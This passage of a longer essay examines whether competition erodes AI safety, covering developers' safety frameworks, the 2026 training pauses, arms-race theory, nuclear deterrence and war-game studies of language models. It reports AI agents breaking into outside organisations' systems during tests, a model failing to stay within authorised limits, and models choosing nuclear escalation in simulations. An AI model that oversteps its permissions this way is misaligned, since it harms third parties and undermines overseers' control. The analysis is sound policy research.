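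OpenAI wrote that the requirement to stay ahead of the rival was meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it does so only in a narrow sense. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could drop to just above 3, and a third company with the same policy could follow. Neither company would fall below the careless rival, but that rival would have set the standard for both.

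The condition about overall risk is also easiest to satisfy when risk is already high. If a rival has publicly released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model may add little danger. Several companies could each truthfully say this about their own model, even if their models together made an attack considerably more likely.

Under a part of the framework that has received less attention, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This is one of several factors in the ordinary review, so OpenAI does not have to announce it publicly.

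These passages show that OpenAI planned for competition to affect its safeguards, but not that it has lowered any safeguard because of a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. The company committed to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures, regardless of what anyone else was doing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment.

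Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this promise. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic no longer requires itself to meet a demanding standard for protecting its models from theft, and instead recommends that standard to the industry.

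An appendix to the policy sets out the circumstances in which Anthropic still promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
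| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

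The last row is not in Anthropic's appendix but follows from what the appendix leaves out. It describes the situation where, in the formal models, the pressure to take risks is strongest. Anthropic's commitments work well when a company is far ahead or has careful rivals, which is when it least needs them.

The case is unusual because Anthropic gave up the promise in response to competition it expected, rather than competition that had already forced it to choose. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

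A company is unlikely to state its motive more clearly than this, but one under commercial pressure would rather blame its rivals than its own wish for revenue. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for revising the policy, including making its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that it had found fixed lists of future safety measures too rigid. It might have made some of these changes even without competitors.

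Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead supports its explanation, because a company that only wanted more revenue would have little reason to make such a promise. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and the promise requires no delay while the race is close. After several later revisions, the July 2026 version still includes the appendix.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. The change therefore made future safety less certain without making any existing model less safe. It is better evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments than that it has weakened safeguards.

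### Shorter tests

Cuts in safety should be easiest to see in testing, because tests take time. When OpenAI published its updated risk framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

Competition had increased over the same period, so the reports fit the argument about racing, but more efficient testing could also explain them. OpenAI wrote that new techniques let it release improved models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Automated tests can take days where people take months, and a company that has already tested several similar models may know better where to look. Shorter tests would not reduce safety if they found the same dangers.

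But more frequent releases are partly a result of competition, since a company without rivals would be in less of a hurry to sell each improvement. To separate the explanations, someone would have to put the same model through both the long review and the short one and compare the results. If the short review missed serious problems, safety would have fallen, but we would still need to know why the company had shortened it.

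In October 2024, Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequency, and it did not link the change to competition with rivals. The longer interval may have improved the testing, so neither the length nor the number of tests reliably measures how careful a developer is.

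### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. Both companies then slowed parts of their work without waiting for a law or a binding agreement with their rivals.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model, had to wait for more secure computing environments.

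OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By its own estimate, monitoring alone took extra computing power equal to about 20% of the power used by the work being monitored. A rival without monitoring could use that extra power for research. The figure varies between kinds of work, but it gives some idea of how much safety measures can slow a developer down.

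OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in by its agents and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also committed in its framework to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The embarrassing break-in, the new danger and the written commitment were all reasons to slow down, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

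eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described OpenAI's measures as a targeted slowdown rather than a freeze, and some training of Astra continued under the stricter rules. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026).

The August restrictions on Astra delayed it only briefly. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted its largest run on 28 August. It began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first decided that Astra might have critical capabilities. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

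In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

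### What the pauses say about competition

These decisions count against a strong version of the racing argument, which holds that no developer can slow down unless its rivals do too. OpenAI gave up research time in August and a product launch in the autumn while several companies were competing with it.

They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that competition makes developers take more risk than they otherwise would. A developer can take more risk because of competition and still stop for an obvious danger. Without competitors, OpenAI might have paused for six months rather than two weeks, or tested its agents more carefully before any of them broke into anything, but nobody outside the company can observe what it would have done.

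The dangers also threatened the developer itself. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its maker to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and could damage the maker's own systems next. A model that ignores the limits its users set is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The formal models predict that even selfish developers will slow down when their own business is in enough danger. A harder test would be a costly pause to prevent harm that would fall almost entirely on other people and that nobody could trace back to the developer.

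It is difficult to say whether rivals gained from OpenAI's August pause. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked OpenAI's Astra level with Anthropic's best model on 7 September 2026. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 was first. But preparing a model like Opus 5.5 takes much longer than a few weeks, so the pause can hardly explain the change. Anthropic had also slowed some of its own work, so this was not a clean test of what happens to a company that pauses alone.

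Counting the publicly known pauses and safety cuts would be a poor guide to how companies usually behave, because a company has much more reason to announce that it paused for safety than that it skipped a test. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a different group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Journalists and former employees report some of the cuts that companies don't announce, but they tend to notice the dramatic ones.

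### Cars, steamboats and social media

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether competition causes a race to the bottom on safety depends on the industry and how governments regulate it. They think it is a mistake to ask whether AI developers in general cut safety under competition.

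Competitive races to cut safety are old and common. American clothing factories neglected fire safety, meatpackers neglected the safety of their workers and their food, and steamboats, mines and early aircraft were all more dangerous than they needed to be. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to externalities. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a company was, so companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to them. The races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs, through inspections, liability for damage or labels describing the product.

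They see self-driving cars as a recent example of safety and success going together. Waymo was reputedly careful and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics have accused of testing unfinished software on its customers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

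Narayanan and Kapoor believe this correlation is causal, but four companies are too few to establish that by themselves, and one of the four had not yet succeeded or failed. The causation could also run the other way. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful and still stay ahead, so the leader would be the safest company even if customers didn't care about safety. A rich parent company could also explain the correlation, by paying for both careful testing and years of losses.

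Narayanan and Kapoor's account of Cruise is more convincing because it includes a mechanism. Cruise lost its licence over safety, and they think this was a large part of why it fell behind Waymo. But a regulator rather than the market imposed that penalty, so the case is stronger evidence for their claim that regulation can end a race than for the idea that competition alone rewards safety.

They offer social media as the opposite case. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and the companies arguably gave too little attention to the effects on users. When a car hits someone, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is very hard to say how much an algorithm contributed to a teenager's unhappiness after years of scrolling, and researchers still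 disagree about the effects in general. People have also had over a century to decide what they expect of carmakers, and much less time to decide what they expect of social media companies.

The comparison helps explain the 2026 pauses. The break-ins resembled car crashes in that they had identifiable victims and investigators could trace them to particular developers, and the companies responded quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should expect much less restraint when the harm is spread across millions of people and many models, as with a general decline of trust in what people read online.

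The same events also show a limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They exclude military uses, and they are mostly concerned with how companies deploy AI and less worried about races to develop it. But the agents that broke into other organisations did so while their developers were still testing them, so rules that apply only once a product reaches customers would have come too late. Even a well-regulated hospital or bank can be targeted by an agent that escapes from a developer's laboratory.

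Regulation can also come long after the race has begun. Steamboat boiler explosions had killed passengers for years before the United States Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838, and Congress did not pass a much stronger one, with federal inspectors, until 1852. It took this long even though the explosions were obvious and easy to attribute to the boilers.

After its August pause, OpenAI proposed in *Pacing our model development* that California change its frontier AI law to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing. This would regulate development directly, which Narayanan and Kapoor generally advise against. It would also require OpenAI's rivals to adopt precautions that OpenAI already takes. That gives OpenAI a selfish reason to support the rule, but the rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

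## Arms races between states and the stability of crises

No legislature can bind both the United States and China the way California can bind every AI developer that works there. States that fear each other have to protect themselves, but one state's defenses can make the others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even among states that only want to be left alone, because none can be sure the others want the same.

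An arms race is a rivalry in which states build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. A security dilemma doesn't always produce one, because two nervous neighbours may each keep more regiments than they need for fifty years without ever speeding up their military buildup.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied war, wrote equations that show when a rivalry will speed up. In his model, a state adds to its armaments in proportion to what its rival has, cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own, and adds a fixed amount for old grievances. If the two states are alike and each has armaments of *x*, then

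yearly change in *x* = *kx* − *ax* + *g*,

where *k* is how strongly each reacts to the other's weapons, *a* is how much the burden holds it back, and *g* is the grievance. Let *a* be 0.5 and *g* be 10. If *k* is 0.3, both states stop at 10/(0.5 − 0.3) = 50. If *k* is 0.4, they stop at 100, so a slightly more nervous pair ends up with twice the weapons. If *k* is 0.5 or more, they never stop.

### When defence looks like attack

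Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, identified two things that make states more or less nervous about each other's weapons.

The risk of an arms race depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a state can cancel each dollar its neighbour spends on attack by spending 50 cents on defence. Both can then be safe on modest budgets. If cancelling each dollar takes two dollars of defence, each state needs to spend twice as much as the other to be safe, which is impossible.

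The other is whether anyone can tell the two apart. A fortress can't invade anybody, so a state that builds one frightens nobody. A tank can defend a border or cross it. The two variables together give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| They look the same | Most dangerous: a peaceful state has to arm as an aggressor would | States alarm each other, but each can still be safe |
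| They look different | Aggression pays, but a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, and others get warning | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack has the advantage matter as much as whether it actually does. In 1914 many European generals believed it did, and they acted on that belief before trench warfare showed they were wrong.

Formal work supports part of this argument. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that divide their resources between arms and other things. As the advantage moves from extreme defence to extreme attack, the only equilibrium outcome changes from peace to war. Even while peace lasts, the states get poorer as attack gets easier, because they must spend more on arms to deter each other, which leaves less to consume and invest.

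Inspectors can count battleships and measure their guns, but examining the computers that run a military AI system may not show whether it is meant for defense or attack. The same image-recognition program can warn a state of an invasion or choose targets for one. States can also change what a system does after an inspection by updating its software.

It is hard to say whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer probably differs between weapons. Cheap drones can help a small army stop an armoured column, but they can also help a large army overwhelm its neighbour's air defences.

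Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace may depend on how much both sides invest. Many people assume that attackers have it because they need only one way in. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10%, the attacker finds 10 flaws, of which the defender has already repaired one, so nine are left to exploit. If each finds 50%, 25 are left. At 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% to about one. Better AI on both sides would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

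The illustration assumes that both sides improve together. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws while the defender still finds only 50%, the attacker has 45 to exploit. Defenders also need time to install fixes, especially in weapons and power stations that run on decades-old software.

Telling attack from defence is also hard here. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan points out that a state may break into a rival's networks just to learn what the rival is planning. But the same access would let it sabotage those networks later, and a rival that discovers the break-in can't tell which the state intended. If AI makes such break-ins easier, states will discover more of them and have to guess the intruder's intent more often.

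### Is there an AI arms race?

In 2015, a group of AI researchers warned that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Five years later, Will Roper, the US Air Force's head of procurement, wrote of a "digital arms race with China". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, replied that there was no such race, though he thought the competition was dangerous for other reasons.

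He took his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. The growth has to come from their rivalry rather than from domestic politics, and the states have to be comparable in strength. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%.

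The United States and China arguably meet the other conditions for an arms race, but Scharre found that military AI did not meet the condition on spending. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Spending that small could hardly have caused an arms race in Wallace's sense. To raise the growth of the whole budget from 5% to 10%, spending on military AI would have had to rise by another $35 billion in a year, to eight times its size.

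Budgets have since grown. For fiscal 2026, the US administration requested about $1 trillion for defence, some 13% more than the year before. The request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that covers drones as well as software and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure. Even if all of that were new spending, it would explain only about a ninth of the increase. China's announced military budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, above Wallace's historical average but below his threshold for a race. China doesn't publish what it spends on military AI, and many outside analysts think its true military budget is larger than announced.

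On these figures, Scharre's conclusion still held in the middle of the decade, though total American spending came closer to an arms race than AI spending did. A much larger budget request for autonomous weapons could change that conclusion within a year.

Spending may also be the wrong way to measure an arms race. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before the First World War, and it would still have been a race if the rest of their budgets had stayed flat. AI is cheaper than battleships, and armies can adapt much of it from products that companies have already paid to develop. Scharre notes that private companies make most of the investment in AI, and he counts this against calling AI competition an arms race because most of that money isn't for weapons. But private investment also means that a state could gain a large military advantage without much change in its defence budget.

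### Whether talk of a race creates one

Scharre advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, because such claims give other states a reason to hurry. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a fuller version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought that the language of a race could make rivals more suspicious and less willing to talk, even if nobody was racing. It could also start a real race, in which states would neglect safety and any winner might hold a dangerous amount of power.

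Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else, although Americans often cited such an effort as a reason to build AI faster and regulate it less.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, with the stated aim of offsetting China's advantage in numbers. A Chinese planner who read that announcement would conclude that the two countries were competing, even if nobody called it a race.

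Both sides can be right, because states can compete in some ways and not in others. China may want AI that runs its factories and guides its missiles without pursuing superintelligence. If so, American officials who confuse these goals will prepare for a race to superintelligence that China hasn't joined.

The effect of gloomy speeches depends on the game the states are playing. If they face the same payoffs as the two AI developers in the original table, the speeches make no difference, because each state would race even against a rival it trusted. But in a stag hunt, a speech that slightly reduces each state's trust in the other can make two careful states reckless.

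The Cold War "missile gap" is a difficult case for both sides of this argument. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful ready to fire. The false claim helped to justify a large American build-up, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its leaders learned the truth.

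### Faster wars and shorter tests

Scharre worried more about two dangers that don't depend on how much anybody spends.

One risk is that states will hand more of a battle to machines because machines react faster. Each step of automation gives one side an advantage until the other side matches it, and then neither is ahead and both have less control over their own forces. Some Chinese scholars have called the end point a battlefield "singularity", where combat moves too fast for people to follow. A government that wanted to stop a war might then find that its forces had already fought the next stage.

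Something similar has happened in financial markets, where firms that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices collapse and often recover before anyone understands why. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly. This works because one regulator has authority over all the traders. Two armies would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves, and each would need to trust that the other's forces had stopped.

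Scharre admits that armies also have a reason to keep control, since no general wants weapons that might start a war without orders. The danger that they will give up control is greatest where a slow response means losing the weapon. Ships already rely on automatic defences against incoming missiles for this reason.

The second danger is that militaries will deploy AI systems before testing them properly. Militaries accept accidents more readily than most employers do. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that airflow caused a crash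 that killed 19 people.

The V-22 shows that a military programme will skip tests to save time, but it is poor evidence about rivalry between states. Its manager blamed a funding deadline, which came from the US budget process rather than from competition with a Russian aircraft. Bureaucracies can rush without a foreign rival, though rivalry could add to the pressure and a war almost certainly would.

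Slow bureaucracies can still rush some steps of a project. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational use, but it went into production before its first test flight. An official in charge of defence purchases later called that "acquisition malpractice". Whether military red tape keeps unready AI out of use therefore depends on which steps it delays.

Armies that want to test AI carefully may not know how. A 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where safety was critical. Scharre recommended that states spend money on better testing and let rivals see it, since spending is more likely to convince a rival than a speech.

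### Do arms races cause wars?

An arms race can waste money or make wars worse. Political scientists have also argued for decades over whether arms races make wars more likely.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) started the statistical debate by examining which serious disputes between major powers ended in war. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, but only three of the other 71. A gap this large would make an arms race one of the best available warnings of war.

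Wallace measured arms races by estimating how fast each state's military spending was growing and multiplying the two rates. This method can count one state's build-up as a race, because growth of 20% on one side and 5% on the other gives the same product as 10% on both. He also counted each pair of opposing states in a war as a separate case, so a single war between three allies and two opponents counted as six. Many of his cases came from the two world wars.

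Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the study with new coding rules and disputes from 1816 to 1970, and found a much weaker relationship. Susan Sample later combined the rival measures of an arms race with the rival lists of disputes to see whether the choice of data explained the disagreement. The third row of the table gives one of her combinations, published in 1997, which applies Diehl's measure to a wider list of major-power disputes.

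| Study | Disputes with an arms race that led to war | Disputes without one that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's figures could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if arms races had no connection with war. But with only 12 wars in the data, he could not rule out a real doubling of the risk either. Sample found a statistically significant positive relationship with every measure and list she used, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars.

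In her figures, war is about three times as likely after an arms race, yet 74% of the disputes during an arms race did not lead to war. More than half of the wars came without an arms race. Richardson had noticed something similar in historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, which mentioned an arms race before only ten.

Even a reliable correlation could be misleading, because these studies include only disputes. If an arms race deters two states from having disputes at all, the data omit that success. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and have ten disputes, three of which become wars. Another 100 pairs don't race and have 40 disputes, four of which become wars. Disputes are three times as likely to escalate during an arms race, 30% against 10%, but the pairs that race have fewer wars.

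Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, so they did not seem to deter conflict.

The harder problem is reverse causation. States arm because they expect to fight. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s because it feared a war with Germany, but few people think British rearmament caused the war that followed. An underlying quarrel can also cause both the arms race and the war. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that separates the start of a dispute from its growth into a war. That helps, but the model can only adjust for hostility that researchers have measured.

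Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked researchers to work out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. If arms races themselves frighten states into war, limiting weapons will help prevent it, but if they are only a symptom of hostility, a treaty on weapons would leave that hostility in place. Scholars still disagree about which is true.

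Sample's *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002) found that when both sides built up their forces, disputes between two major states or two minor ones were more likely to escalate, but disputes between a major and a minor state were not. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances.

This is a reason to worry about the United States and China, which are both major powers and could fight over Taiwan. But most of the wars in these studies happened before nuclear weapons existed. The largest arms race since then, between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted for decades without a direct war. A common explanation is that both sides feared nuclear retaliation.

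### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive a surprise attack. If a state can destroy its enemy's cities even after being hit, the enemy has nothing to gain by striking first. States therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines or move others around on trucks.

AI could weaken this arrangement while working as designed. Suppose a state trains software to search sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted radio signals for signs of an enemy's submarines and missile trucks. The state may only want to limit the damage if war comes. But if the software works, both sides know that the enemy could lose its weapons in a first strike.

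Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in 1960 how each side's fear of being attacked can feed the other's. For example, suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 80 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, and nothing if there is no war. If it puts the probability that the rival is about to strike at *q*, it loses 100*q* on average by waiting and 80 by striking, so it waits unless *q* is above 80%. If better tracking lets it destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground, so that it loses only 30 by striking first, it will strike if *q* is above 30%.

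The rival can make the same calculation and see that the first state now has less reason to wait. This gives the rival more reason to use its own weapons before it loses them, which raises *q* for the first state and adds to the pressure on it. This process can lead to war even if neither government wants one or misunderstands the other.

A state that fears losing its weapons has less drastic options than striking first, but several of them are also dangerous. It can build more missiles, plan to launch them as soon as its radars report an attack, which leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. In late 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is sensible, but it doesn't address this problem, because the humans in control can still fear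 losing the missiles.

### Can AI find the hidden weapons?

A successful first strike has to find nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, which is much harder than finding most of them. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. That leaves about a one in three chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine may carry dozens of warheads. If the chance of destroying each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of missing at least one falls to 4%. If the country instead had 50 missile trucks, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each would miss five on average.

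Assuming that submarines are detected independently is generous in one respect, because a breakthrough that makes one visible probably makes its sister ships visible too. If the defender then finds a way to fool the software, all of them may become hidden again at once.

There are also physical obstacles. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves after a short distance, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can pick out a faint signal from a noisy recording, but it can't recover a sound that never reached a microphone. On land, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight. That leaves a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres, although roads and terrain will rule out much of it. The attacker therefore has to follow every truck continuously, through cloud and under bridges.

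In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the official American survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that these improvements and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy, even without a breakthrough in AI.

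Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND asked specialists about these questions for a 2018 study, and opinions divided roughly three ways. Some thought AI was unlikely ever to do such difficult tasks well enough to matter. Others thought it might, and were alarmed. A third group expected the enemy to learn to deceive it, for example with decoys or false data.

Doubts about the technology deter an attacker more than they reassure a defender. An attacker who is 95% sure of finding every submarine ought to be deterred by the 5% chance of missing one, but a defender who sees a 5% chance that the enemy can find them all may conclude that its deterrent is no longer reliable. The enemy can't easily reassure the defender, because no state can prove that it lacks a secret ability, and a state that has one will hide it so that the other side doesn't fix the weakness. Fear that AI can find the submarines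 could therefore destabilize a crisis years before AI can do so, or even if it never can.

AI might also help to keep the peace. Better surveillance could show a frightened government that its rival's bombers are still in their hangars. But this helps only if the government trusts the software's reports and has time to read them.

### Crises played by language models

Governments are already exploring AI as an aid to analysis and planning in crises. Several researchers have tried to find out what kind of advice language models would give by having them play the leaders of states.

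In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack over 14 turns. All five models showed some tendency to escalate. The countries often built up weapons in response to each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

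*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The players led two nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

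In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The action came from 30 described options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one, and it told only that player that the change was accidental.

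At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went beyond nuclear threats. In 76% of the games, a player threatened or carried out strikes with strategic weapons, the kind that destroy a country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. According to Payne's main text, accidents caused the other two wars when GPT-5.2 had picked options one or more steps lower, but some of the paper's footnotes describe these wars as GPT-5.2's own choices.

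Eight of the 30 options involved concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in more than 300 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. When one side made a nuclear threat or took another nuclear step, the other side backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game to the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated to that level every time and won 75% of them. Opponents that had come to expect restraint were unprepared. A government that tested such a model in an exercise without a deadline might conclude that it was a cautious adviser, and then consult it in a crisis where time was running out, such as one in which leaders believe that their submarines will soon be easy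 to find.

The deadlines came with particular scenarios, however, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The threat of imminent attack may have mattered more than the deadline. Twenty-one games are also too few to show much about how a given model would behave in a given scenario.

The rules probably encouraged aggression. Each game had victory conditions and produced a winner, and some scenarios presented the player with an opportunity that might never come again. A model that plays to win such a game may be doing what the user appears to want, so its play doesn't show that it would recommend a nuclear strike to a president who asked for advice. Payne himself describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

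The most important omission is a human comparison group that played the same game. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and more easily swayed by the scenario's wording. But that study used older models and a different simulation, and experts in an exercise know that nobody will die.

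Payne suggests two explanations for the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, or human restraint may be weaker than it looks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, but there have been few such crises, and some may have ended well by luck.

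## Harms that build up from ordinary use

Some harms build up over years from choices so small that nobody thinks of them as decisions. A nuclear crisis, by contrast, lasts days or weeks, and everyone in it knows that something is wrong.

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described a harm that built up from ordinary choices. People travelling to and from Ithaca, New York, mostly drove or flew, but only the train ran reliably in all weather. Driving on a sunny day was sensible for each traveller, but together these travellers left the railway with too few passengers. It ended the service, even though people would have wanted the train in a snowstorm. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions.

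Ordinary use of AI can leave everyone worse off, even when each use helps the user. Suppose a programmer saves 20 minutes by asking a chatbot instead of a public forum. An answer on the forum would have saved 100 later readers 30 seconds each, beyond what their own chatbots could save them. Those readers lose 50 minutes in total without noticing. If every programmer does the same, each one loses more time to missing forum answers than they save by asking a chatbot.

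As experts find fewer questions on the forum, they visit less often, and a question that used to get a reply within an hour now waits three days. The chatbot then becomes the better choice even for people who preferred the forum. The change is also hard to reverse, because a programmer who goes back finds few people to answer, and the experts have no reason to return until programmers start asking questions there again.

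If the chatbot instead saves her 60 minutes, programmers as a group are better off even though people stop using the forum. A fall in the number of questions therefore doesn't by itself show harm.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

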